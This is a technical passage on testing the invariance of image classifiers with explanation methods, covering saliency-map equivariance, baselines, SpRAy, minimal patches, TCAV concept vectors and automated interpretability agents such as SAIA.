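
If shifting an image doesn't change a classifier's output, for image x and all images near it, then the gradient map of the shifted x is the gradient map of x shifted by the same amount. The argument requires invariance near x as well as at x, because a gradient describes how the output changes around a point.

Step 2 fails for a rotation by 45 degrees, because interpolation mixes neighbouring pixels and Pᵀ no longer undoes P. The maps can then differ even if the classifier is perfectly invariant. Step 2 also fails for a change in brightness. If doubling every pixel value leaves the output unchanged, step 1 gives 2∇f(2x) = ∇f(x), so the gradient at the brighter image has the same pattern but half the size.

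### Baselines and pixel encodings

Many saliency methods compare the image with a baseline, and an unsuitable baseline can break the symmetry. Integrated Gradients, for instance, multiplies its average gradient by x − b, the difference between the image x and the baseline b. On two-pixel images, the classifier f = x₁ + x₂ is invariant to mirroring. Its gradient is always (1,1), so Integrated Gradients gives x − b.

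| Image | Map with baseline (0,0) | Map with baseline (0.5,0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0.5,0) |
| (0,1), its mirror image | (0,1) | (−0.5,1) |

With the black baseline, the map flips with the image. With the other baseline, the second map is (−0.5,1) when it should be (0,0.5), even though the classifier gives both images the same output. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that Integrated Gradients is equivariant for an invariant model if the transformation only rearranges pixels and leaves the baseline unchanged. The same holds for methods that replace one pixel at a time with its baseline value. Gradient SHAP uses a random baseline, which the transformation generally does change.

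A baseline of zeros has a different problem, because its meaning depends on how the software encodes pixels. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. It differed from the first only in the first layer's biases (constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum), which they adjusted to cancel the shift. The networks therefore gave the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images.

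The maps from several methods still differed. For example, a neuron might have weight 2 and take a black background pixel as input. In the first network, the pixel is 0 and the bias is 0, so the output and the gradient times the input are both 0. In the second network, the pixel is −1 and the bias is 2. The output is still 0, but the gradient times the input is −2, so the black background appears to matter.

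Plain gradients and Guided Backprop, a modified version of the gradient, gave the same maps for both networks. Three methods gave different maps: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Integrated Gradients did give matching maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts along with the images. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the maps no longer matched, and the checkerboard showed up in the saliency map.

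### Scores and guarantees for different methods

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how far an explanation e departs from the expected behaviour with two scores:

Inv = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)]

Equiv = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g e(x)]

The sums run over all transformations g in the group G, and s is the similarity of two explanations. For numerical explanations, s is the cosine similarity. For yes-or-no explanations, it is the share of entries that agree. A score of 1 means perfect invariance or equivariance on that image. For very large groups, the sums run over a random sample of transformations instead.

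They also prove which methods are certain to behave correctly when the model is exactly invariant.

| Type of explanation | Example | Expected behaviour | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency from gradients | Integrated Gradients | equivariant | pixels only change places, baseline is invariant |
| Saliency from replacing pixels | Feature Ablation | equivariant | same as above |
| Example importance from the loss | influence functions | invariant | none |
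| Example importance from a layer's activations | SimplEx | invariant | the layer is invariant |
| Concept-based | concept vectors | invariant | the layer is invariant |

Influence functions use the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises) with respect to the network's weights. The proof for influence functions therefore requires the model to stay invariant when the weights change slightly, which an invariant architecture ensures but training does not. For instance, the two-pixel model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is invariant to mirroring if training makes both weights equal. But its gradient with respect to the weights is (1,0) for the image (1,0) and (0,1) for its mirror image, so the two images can have different influential examples.

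Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments included three image datasets. For FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, they added a black border to the images and used 100 wrap-around shifts. Their network had wrap-around padding, global average pooling and no downsampling, so it was exactly invariant. For the colour photographs in CIFAR-100 and STL-10, they used a residual network designed for reflections and rotations in steps of 45 degrees, but tested it only with reflections and quarter turns to avoid interpolation.

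On FashionMNIST, Gradient SHAP produced very different maps for shifted copies of an image that had the same class probabilities. In five examples chosen to illustrate the problem, the similarity between maps was 0.06 to 0.21. Example importance was consistently invariant when computed from the loss, but when it was computed from activations, its invariance depended on the layer. For the STL-10 network, one activation-based method had an invariance score of 0.98 with an invariant layer and 0.64 with an equivariant one, measured on photographs from another collection.

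### Small changes in output, large changes in the map

These guarantees require exact invariance, and a model that is only almost invariant can have much less stable explanations. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a residual network that stayed almost invariant during training while its gradients lost their equivariance. They saw the same in a FashionMNIST network that flattened its feature maps and had learned its invariance from shifted training images. Shifting an image hardly changed this network's outputs but changed its saliency maps considerably.

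This can happen because a term that barely changes a classifier's output can still have a steep slope. Suppose the output is an invariant function plus a ripple, 0.01 sin(1000x₁). Mirroring the image changes the output by at most 0.02, which few users would notice. But the ripple's slope varies between −10 and 10, so it can dominate the gradient.

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, compared the stability of maps and predictions on ImageNet photographs. They changed each photograph by increasing amounts, until the probability of its class had fallen by at least 10 percent on average. For geometric changes, they applied the same change to the original map before correlating it with the new one. To get a score, they divided the average stability of the map by the average stability of the probability, so a value below 1 means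 the map is less stable than the prediction. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained with strong augmentation, on the 391 photographs it classified correctly.

| Method | Brightness | Rotation | Scaling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| LRP (most stable version) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

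Interpolation probably lowers the scores for rotation and scaling, but the gradient scored only 0.25 even for shifts by whole pixels, which need no interpolation. Training with less augmentation made almost no difference.

Guided Backprop had the most stable maps, but this is not a reason to trust it. Tětková and Hansen cite earlier work showing that it partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the model. They also blackened the pixels that each method ranked highest, and Guided Backprop was worse than most other methods at finding pixels that affected the prediction. An edge detector would have the same flaw in an extreme form, because its output moves with the image and does not depend on the classifier at all.

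### Requiring maps to change when predictions change

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, try to penalise such maps by measuring two things:

- Consistency is the average similarity of the maps when a transformation leaves the prediction unchanged, after undoing any movement.
- Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity of the maps when the prediction changes, either because of a transformation or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training.

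The COSE score is the harmonic mean of consistency c and sensitivity s, 2cs/(c + s). Apart from effects at the image's edges, a method that returns the same uniform map for every image and model has a consistency of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE score is 0.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on convolutional networks and transformers, using five data sets. GradCAM, which combines the feature maps of a late layer into a coarse heat map, had the highest overall score at 64.7 percent. Integrated Gradients scored 61.3 percent, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 57.9 percent. GradCAM was especially consistent, but its broad highlighted areas made it less sensitive. Its score fell to 44.0 percent with a ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species, where small details matter.

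A correct explanation can fail either half of COSE. A prediction can keep its label while its probability drops sharply, and a faithful map might well change. If a classifier separates two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of pixels, the gradient of that sum is the same for every image. A map of this gradient correctly stays the same when brightening an image changes its label, but COSE would penalise it.

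Transformers had higher average COSE scores than convolutional networks for every method. However, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, found that GradCAM and related methods had limited robustness on transformers whose attention covers the whole image. These results may not conflict, because COSE combines stability with sensitivity. The benchmark also found that attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, gave stable maps that located objects poorly.

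Some methods also fail on newer architectures in ways that a stability test would miss. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report that GradCAM's map was nearly uniform on EfficientViT, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. A uniform map looks the same after any shift or quarter turn, so it would get a perfect equivariance score. They also found that earlier LRP rules could lose all the relevance they were meant to distribute, or inflate it severalfold, while the resulting maps still highlighted the right objects. Their method avoids this on most architectures they tested, and they prove that its maps are equivariant under certain conditions.

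### From the stability of a map to the invariance of a model

A classifier can have perfectly equivariant maps on the tested images and still not be invariant. For the two-pixel images, let f be the larger of x₁ and x₂/2. At (1,0) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1,0). At the mirror image (0,1), the output is 0.5 and the gradient is (0,0.5). The second map points in the same direction as the mirrored first map, so their cosine similarity is 1 even though the output has halved. Heat maps usually hide the difference too, because software rescales each one to the same range of colours.

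The inference is valid in one case, when ∇f(Px) = P∇f(x) holds exactly for every possible image. Then f(Px) − f(x) has zero gradient everywhere, so it is constant. Permuting the pixels of a uniformly grey image leaves the image unchanged, so the constant is zero and the classifier is invariant. But no one can check every possible image, and a cosine similarity of 1 does not establish exact equality.

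An unstable map is also weak evidence against invariance. If the map is computed with a random baseline, it can change even when the classifier is perfectly invariant. If the map uses plain gradients and the transformation only rearranges pixels, a mismatch does prove that the classifier isn't exactly invariant, but the change in output may be negligible, as in the ripple example. Even the Lie derivative measures only how fast the output changes, not how much it changes over a whole range of transformations.

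### How averaging can hide a failure

Any explanation can be made invariant by averaging it over the orbit of the image:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx).

As with averaged outputs, starting from a transformed copy of x only reorders the terms in the average. Crabbé and van der Schaar used this averaging to stabilise concept-based explanations on FashionMNIST. The invariance score rose as they averaged over more shifts and reached 1 when they included all of them.

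Averaging saliency maps requires the extra step of first moving each map back to the original position. Otherwise, averaging over every wrap-around shift would turn even a perfectly equivariant map into a uniform one. *DAVE* (2026) uses a related average for vision transformers. It averages over only small transformations and suppresses parts of the map that don't move with the image.

Averaging makes the explanation symmetric even if the classifier is not. The next table uses gradient times input to compare f = x₁ + x₂, which is invariant to mirroring, with f = x₁, which does not depend on the right-hand pixel.

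| Classifier | Map for (1,0) | Map for (0,1), mirrored back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| x₁ | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0.5,0) |

After rescaling, the two averages are the same heat map, with all the weight on the bright pixel. But the second classifier outputs 1 for the image and 0 for its mirror image. Averaging hides this failure of invariance, which the individual maps reveal.

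For plain gradients, one can say exactly what the average describes. Let F(x) be the average of f(gx) over the group. If the transformations only rearrange pixels, differentiating F gives

∇F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹∇f(gx),

which is the average of the gradient maps after moving each one back. It is therefore a correct explanation of F, the classifier one would get by averaging the outputs over all transformed copies. F is always invariant, even if f is not. Crabbé and van der Schaar accordingly advise averaging only when the model itself is invariant, which requires comparing its outputs first.

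### Clustering saliency maps

Another way to combine local explanations is to look for patterns across a whole data set. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) does this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size and shape.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which treats the maps as a network of neighbours and looks for weakly connected parts.
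4. Use the eigenvalues from this calculation to estimate how many separate groups there are, and inspect the most distinct ones.

They used SpRAy to analyze how an older type of classifier, which does not use a deep network, classified photographs of horses. SpRAy found four groups of maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from horse pictures barely changed the output of a deep network trained on the same data.

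The tag appeared in two groups because one contained portrait pictures and the other landscape pictures. SpRAy compares maps location by location, so the same cue in two places can look like two strategies. This complicates the study of invariance, because a classifier that recognises an object equally well anywhere should produce maps that move with the object, and the clustering may split those maps by position. Aligning the maps first would prevent the split, but it would also merge the maps of a classifier that treats the positions differently. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes a later version of the procedure with a choice of distance measures and an option to pool neighbouring values. Pooling reduces the effect of small shifts but would not group cues at opposite ends of the picture.

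SpRAy can still suggest which invariances to test. For the deep network, it revealed that some aeroplane predictions relied on the padding added to make the pictures square. Inspecting individual maps had not revealed this. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output, so the network was not invariant to it.

A group of maps that highlight the intended feature is less informative. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), half the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into a group that the network recognised by colour and a group that it recognised by shape. The shape group doesn't show that the network ignores colour on those images, since none of them were red. Colouring a white 7 red and checking whether the network then classifies it as a zero would test this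 directly.

### Minimal patches that preserve a prediction

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, build a global account from explanations that already involve running the classifier on altered images. They divide a photograph into 49 patches and search for small sets that preserve at least 90 percent of the original class probability when the rest are blurred. Such a set is a minimal sufficient explanation if no smaller set within it also reaches 90 percent.

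Each explanation shows a kind of invariance for a single photograph: blurring every patch outside it lowers the class probability by no more than a tenth. This doesn't extend to blurring only some of those patches, because a partly restored background could contain something that misleads the classifier. It also doesn't cover shifts or rotations, which the study did not test.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the search for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They also removed patches from each minimal set and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half the original probability. The table gives averages per photograph.

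| Network | Minimal sets found | Patches per set | Smaller sets keeping half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The Swin transformer's confidence declined gradually as patches disappeared, while the ResNet's often collapsed. A network can also withstand missing patches by having several alternative sets of patches, any one of which is enough. The DeiT trained to imitate a convolutional network had more minimal sets than the ordinary DeiT, but far fewer smaller sets that kept half the probability. Two networks can therefore tolerate hidden parts of an object for different reasons, and a single accuracy figure on partly covered images would not show this difference.

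The difference did not come mainly from attention. Layer normalisation rescales activations across channels, while batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. Replacing layer with batch normalisation cut the value in the last column from about 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt with smaller filters, and from 4,276 to 943 in a modified Swin transformer.

Jiang and colleagues also used saliency maps from one network to choose which parts of a photograph to give another. Regions chosen from the maps of older convolutional networks worked well for all the networks, but the older networks were much less confident when given only the regions chosen from ConvNeXt's maps. So even when two networks classify the full photograph the same way, hiding the same part of it can change one prediction but not the other.

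## Testing invariance with concept vectors

Concept vectors can help show whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, because the user defines the concept with example images. If the examples differ in position or size, the vectors also provide evidence about invariance, such as whether stripes count as much on the left of a picture as on the right. A saliency map scores pixels, so it doesn't directly show either.

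### From example images to a TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept vectors and a score called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Testing the concept "striped" on the class "zebra" takes five steps.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
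3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the "zebra" logit rises as the activations start to move along v.
5. Count the zebra pictures for which it rises. Their share is the TCAV score.

The quantity in step 4 is the directional derivative

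S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where a stands for the activations of picture x in the chosen layer and h for the rest of the network, from that layer to the logit. Suppose the layer has two neurons, and for one picture the logit rises by 3 per unit of the first and falls by 1 per unit of the second. If v is (0.8, 0.6), the derivative is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, so moving towards "striped" raises the logit.

Any two sets of pictures give a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train many vectors for each concept, typically 500, each with a different set of random pictures. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the score they expect from a meaningless direction. In one layer, this test eliminated a high score for "dotted" on zebras. A later version also trains vectors to separate random pictures from other random pictures, and uses their average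 score as the chance level.

The TCAV score is a global explanation because it covers all the tested pictures of a class with one vector. Kim and colleagues compared it with saliency maps on networks trained on pictures with captions written on them. They removed the captions to test whether each network relied on the object or the text, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who saw saliency maps instead correctly picked whether the object or the caption mattered more 52 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

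The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative. Five zebra pictures with derivatives of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and −3 give a score of 0.8, although the average derivative is only 0.12. This makes TCAV a poor measure of insensitivity to a concept. A score of 0.5 can come from a classifier that hardly responds to stripes, or from one that responds strongly, positively for half the class and negatively for the other half. If every derivative is exactly zero, the score is 0, the same as for a classifier whose "zebra" logit always falls along the stripes direction.

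### Stripes on the left and on the right

Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's feature maps before training the linear classifier, so a concept vector has a separate weight for each channel at each position and could represent "striped on the left". But ordinary example pictures show stripes in many places, so training doesn't consistently favour one side, and the vectors represent stripes anywhere, on average. A high TCAV score doesn't show whether the network uses stripes everywhere or only in one part of the picture.

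In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test by controlling where the concept appears. They created Elements, a data set of computer-drawn images with four objects each. The objects vary in shape, colour and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped squares", so the concepts that matter for each class are known in advance. One version adds classes that also depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left".

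For the concept "striped left", Nicolson and colleagues used example images in which all the objects were striped and on the left. They made matching sets for the right and for other concepts, and trained 30 vectors per concept, each with different random images as negative examples.

They also checked whether the vectors had picked up the position. For this they arranged a vector's weights by position and channel again and calculated the spatial norm at each position (i, j),

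N(i, j) = √(Σ v(i, j, c)²),

where the sum runs over the channels c. The norm is large wherever the vector has large weights of either sign. A plain average could be zero there, because positive and negative weights cancel.

The norms were high in roughly the part of the layer that corresponded to the concept's position in the example images. When stripes could appear anywhere in those images, each vector had an irregular pattern that depended on its random negative examples, but the average over many vectors was uniform. We therefore can't draw conclusions about position from one vector.

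For the class "striped triangles on the left", both the ordinary and left versions of the vectors for "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores, but the scores of the right versions often did not differ significantly from chance. The ordinary vectors alone would not have revealed the class's dependence on position. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network is not translation-invariant with respect to these two concepts, which agrees with the definition of the class.

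The test covers one concept and one class at a time, so it is narrower than the experiments in which Biscione and Bowers moved whole objects across a canvas. A network could treat stripes the same on both sides but colours differently.

Photographs don't allow the same control over position, so Nicolson and colleagues greyed out either the middle or the edges of the example pictures when testing a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They show two classes, one of them anemone fish. For each class, at least one concept had a TCAV score above chance in one version ("edges" or "middle") and below chance in the other. They chose these classes as illustrations, so the result doesn't show how common such differences are.

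Nicolson and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer on the Elements version with position-dependent classes. Left and right vectors again had different TCAV scores, but the differences were much smaller than for a ResNet-50 on the same data. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Spatial norms can't show the position in a transformer's vectors.

### A layer with two positions

A small example shows what we can prove with such comparisons. Suppose a layer has two activations, the strength of stripes on the left and on the right. The left concept vector is (1, 0), the right one is (0, 1), and the position-free one is (0.71, 0.71), also of length 1. The table gives the directional derivatives for three possible class scores.

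| Class score | Left vector | Right vector | Position-free vector | Same score if the sides swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | no |
| left + right | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | yes |
| 2 × left + right | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | no |

The first model ignores stripes on the right. Its TCAV score is 1 for the left vector and 0 for the right one, which shows that the model is not invariant. The score for the position-free vector is also 1, so that score alone does not show the failure.

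The third model is not invariant either, since stripes of strength 1 give a class score of 2 on the left and 1 on the right. But both derivatives are positive, so the left and right vectors both have a TCAV score of 1, as they do for the invariant model in the second row. Equal TCAV scores therefore don't show that a model is invariant.

Comparing the sizes of the derivatives would show that the third model is not invariant, and Kim and colleagues mention a measure based on size as a possibility. Another option is their relative concept vector, found by training the linear classifier to separate two related concepts instead of one concept from random pictures. For left against right stripes, this vector would be (0.71, −0.71). The derivative along it is 0 for the invariant model and 0.71 for the other two.

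In these three models the derivative is the same for every picture, so each TCAV score must be 0 or 1. The same happens in the last convolutional layer of the networks Nicolson and colleagues studied, because no nonlinear operation follows it. They therefore leave that layer out.

A nonlinear model can have unequal TCAV scores even when it is invariant. Suppose the class score is the larger of the two activations, so swapping the sides doesn't change it. The derivative along the left vector is 1 when the stripes are stronger on the left and 0 when they are stronger on the right. If the stripes are stronger on the left in 90 of 100 pictures in the class and on the right in the other 10, the TCAV scores are 0.9 for the left vector and 0.1 for the right.

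Adding a copy of each picture with the sides swapped would make both scores 0.5. A difference in TCAV scores is therefore evidence against invariance only if the concept appears equally on both sides across the class pictures. The left and right vectors must also be matching copies of each other in the layer, and the difference must be larger than the variation between training runs. Photographers tend to centre a fish, so in the ImageNet examples a difference between edges and middle could come from the layout of the photographs.

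A right-hand score close to chance is also weak evidence that the network ignores the right side, since failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. On Elements, one can test this more directly by drawing the same striped triangle on each side and comparing the logits. Concept vectors are more useful for photographs, where it is hard to move only a zebra's stripes, but the test is also harder to interpret there.

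### Vectors that ignore position by design

Many methods since TCAV don't give each position its own weight. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes some that average each feature map first and others, such as Net2Vec, that examine one position of the layer at a time. With averaging or summing, the concept vector has one weight per channel. In the two-position example it would be (0.71, 0.71) whatever the examples showed, so it could not distinguish left from right.

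Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, compared both kinds of vector in a ResNet-50, using objects such as cars, dogs and buildings. They measured how far flipping a picture, removing its colour, adding noise or changing its background moves the activations along the concept vector:

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖,

where Δz is the change in the activations and v has length 1. R is 1 if the activations never move along v. For horizontal flips, it was 0.989 for standard vectors and 0.995 for those with one weight per channel.

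Both values are high, but even a meaningless vector would score close to 1, because two unrelated directions are almost at right angles in a space with many thousands of dimensions. The measure also concerns only the concept vector and the layer, so it doesn't show whether flipping a picture changes the network's class scores.

A vector with one weight per channel can still respond to position if the channels themselves encode position. Many vectors for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky often appears there and suggests an outdoor scene. This response was much weaker with one weight per channel but did not disappear. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the padding at the borders reveals where the corners are, which fits the earlier finding that averaging a feature map doesn't remove all information about position.

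They also suggest, but do not test, taking the maximum of each feature map instead of the sum, which should make a concept vector insensitive to object size as well as position. If an object covers more of a map but its activations are no stronger, the sum rises while the maximum stays the same.

### Directions for object size

A linear classifier suits concepts that are either present or absent, such as "striped". Size is a matter of degree, so in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021) replaced the classifier with a linear regression that predicts an object's size from a layer's activations. The regression's coefficients form a vector along which the predicted size increases.

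The size of an object first had to be separated from the size of the image in pixels. Images of random noise in different sizes were fed into InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015. A regression on averaged feature maps predicted the image size almost perfectly, although the images contained no objects. The prediction failed when the average included only positions that padding could not affect. Resizing an image therefore changes a signal from the borders, which moving a camera closer to an object would not do.

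The main experiment used photographs of albatrosses, kites (the birds) and racing cars, with 365 to 441 per class, all kept at 299 by 299 pixels. Each photograph had one marked object, whose size was measured as the share of the photograph inside its bounding box. The regression predicted this size from the average of each feature map. It was trained on 70 percent of the photographs in a class and tested on the rest, and this was repeated 25 times. The table gives the average R² for albatrosses. Negative values mean that the regression did worse than always predicting the average size.

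| Stage of InceptionV3 | True sizes | Shuffled sizes | True sizes, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | −3.12 | −20.6 | −14.4 |
| Block 3 | 0.59 | −1.81 | −0.47 |
| Block 8 | 0.84 | −0.98 | −0.06 |
| Block 10 | 0.54 | −1.24 | 0.08 |
| Logits | −0.12 | −3.90 | −0.13 |

Size was easiest to predict in block 8 of the trained network, and the regression failed at the logits. The other two classes and a ResNet-50 gave similar results. Graziani and colleagues conclude that the network becomes invariant to object size only in its last layers.

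The first half of this conclusion is well supported, since the middle layers clearly contain information about size. The failure at the logits is weaker evidence for invariance. The regression had 1,000 logits as inputs and only about 300 training photographs, so it could fit chance patterns and then do badly on new photographs. It did much better with the true sizes than with shuffled ones, which suggests some information about size remained. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that a linear regression can miss information stored in another form.

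Even if size could be predicted perfectly from the logits, the "albatross" logit might not depend on size, because the information could be in the other 999 logits. A more direct test would take the directional derivative of the "albatross" logit along the size vector, as TCAV does for stripes, or compare the logit for the same bird at several sizes.

The information in the middle layers is usable, though. Graziani and colleagues retrained the network to estimate the area of cell nuclei in microscope images, which depends on size. Cutting the network off after block 8 reduced the average error from 82 to 55 pixels.

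Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues had earlier tested whether one size vector works for different kinds of object (*Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, 2020). They trained the regression on 220 albatross photographs, using block 8 and the square root of the size measure above, and then applied it to other photographs.

| Tested on | R², ordinary regression | R², regression with few feature maps |
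|---|---|---|
| Other albatrosses | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kites | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Racing cars | 0.09 | 0.56 |

The second regression has a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and it kept about 40 of the layer's 1,280 feature maps. Its success on cars suggests that part of the size signal is the same for very different objects. If the regression relied only on large birds filling more of the feature maps that detect birds, and so raising their averages, it would not carry over to cars. The lower values for kites and cars suggest that another part of the signal is specific to each class.

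Andrearczyk and colleagues propose the same approach for rotation. The regression would have to predict the sine and cosine of the angle rather than the angle itself, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same orientation.

### Vectors that represent more than their label

All these tests assume that a vector represents the concept it is named after, but it may also represent whatever tends to accompany that concept. For example, a photograph with a larger albatross usually has less sky, so a size vector may partly represent the amount of sky.

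Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network correctly recognised the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it probably did not rely on red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were similar, so the score for "red" included the effect of "triangle". Someone who trusted the score would wrongly conclude that the classifier is not invariant to colour. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the outputs would correct this mistake.

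A vector can separate the examples accurately and still have this problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a vector for each of 148 concepts, collected images that each vector wrongly accepted, and trained a second vector with only these mistakes as positive examples. The second vectors never had a positive example of the concept, yet they recognised it with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the first vectors. In another test, replacing the backgrounds of the pictures reduced the accuracy of standard vectors from 83 to 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

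One remedy is to use more varied examples, such as horses on beaches as well as in fields. Another is to separate the vectors afterwards. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a method that makes the vectors of different concepts orthogonal (at right angles). If "triangle" is (0, 1) and "red" is (0.8, 0.6), subtracting the part of "red" that points along "triangle" leaves (0.8, 0). The method can only separate a concept from co-occurring concepts that someone has already identified.

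### Disagreement between layers

TCAV scores for the same concept and class can indicate opposite effects in different layers. For "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" raised the class score in one layer and lowered it in the next, although both layers represented crosses well. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, when half the layers score above chance and half below, to 1, when all score above or all score below. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. However, 23 percent of the Elements combinations and 14 percent of the ImageNet combinations scored 0.5 or less.

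They also prove that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every image only if the operation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats along the concept vector. ReLU does not have this form. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output unchanged, so no single vector after the ReLU can match both effects.

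Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the vectors from different layers into one and reports more consistent results. A combined vector is convenient for getting a single result for a concept, but finding the layer where a network stops distinguishing left from right still requires a separate vector for each layer.

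### The choice of negative examples

Nicolson and colleagues also trained vectors for signs of skin cancer, such as irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as negative examples, accuracy was only 50 to 65 percent. Using images without visible blood vessels instead raised it to between 60 and 75 percent, but the vectors for regular and irregular vessels then became more similar to each other than to most other concept vectors. They may have represented the presence of vessels rather than their pattern. Nicolson and colleagues consider neither set of vectors suitable for interpretation.

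The positive examples were also biased. The vector for dark borders, a flaw in some of the photographs, had high spatial norms mainly at the top. Randomly flipping the example images made the vector more accurate, but its norms remained uneven. Balancing the examples this way is useful for a concept that shouldn't depend on position, whereas a test of position needs examples that differ in position and as little else as possible.

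A concept vector also varies with the random pictures chosen for the negative set. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that this variance is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures, so ten times as many pictures cut it to about a tenth. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling as pictures are added. If a picture's derivative is almost zero, a tiny change in the vector can reverse its sign, which changes how TCAV counts the picture. This is a problem for tests of invariance, because a classifier that ignores the concept would produce derivatives near zero.

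For a fixed supply of random pictures, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend training several vectors on smaller sets and averaging their TCAV scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of vectors. *α-TCAV* (2026) argues that this method takes more computing time and makes the scores underconfident. It attributes the original instability to the all-or-nothing count of signs, which also hides the difference between left + right and 2 × left + right.

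## Describing invariances in words

A concept vector can only test a concept that someone has already thought of and collected pictures for. Systems built on language models propose the attributes themselves, run experiments on the classifier, and summarise the result in a sentence, such as "the classifier prefers vases with flowers in them". Such a sentence is a global explanation, and it usually describes something the classifier is not invariant to.

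### From captions to experiments

Early systems wrote their descriptions without running experiments. MILAN, from 2021, described a neuron in words based on the images that activated it most. If all the top-scoring vases contain flowers, such a description will probably mention flowers, even if they don't affect the score. MAIA (multimodal automated interpretability agent), which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, added experiments. In MAIA, a language model that can read images wrote short programs that combined tools for generating pictures, editing them and measuring a network's response.

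*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SAIA, which adds a step for revising its conclusion that MAIA did not have. For the class "teddy bear", SAIA works as follows.

1. **Propose.** The language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) lists attributes that might affect the score. It can look up the ImageNet pictures with the highest scores for ideas.
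2. **Generate or edit.** It writes code that creates pictures of teddy bears, or alters existing ones, so that an attribute varies.
3. **Measure.** The classifier scores each picture.
4. **Revise.** The language model drops or changes its hypotheses and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it settles on a description, such as "teddy bears in educational settings".
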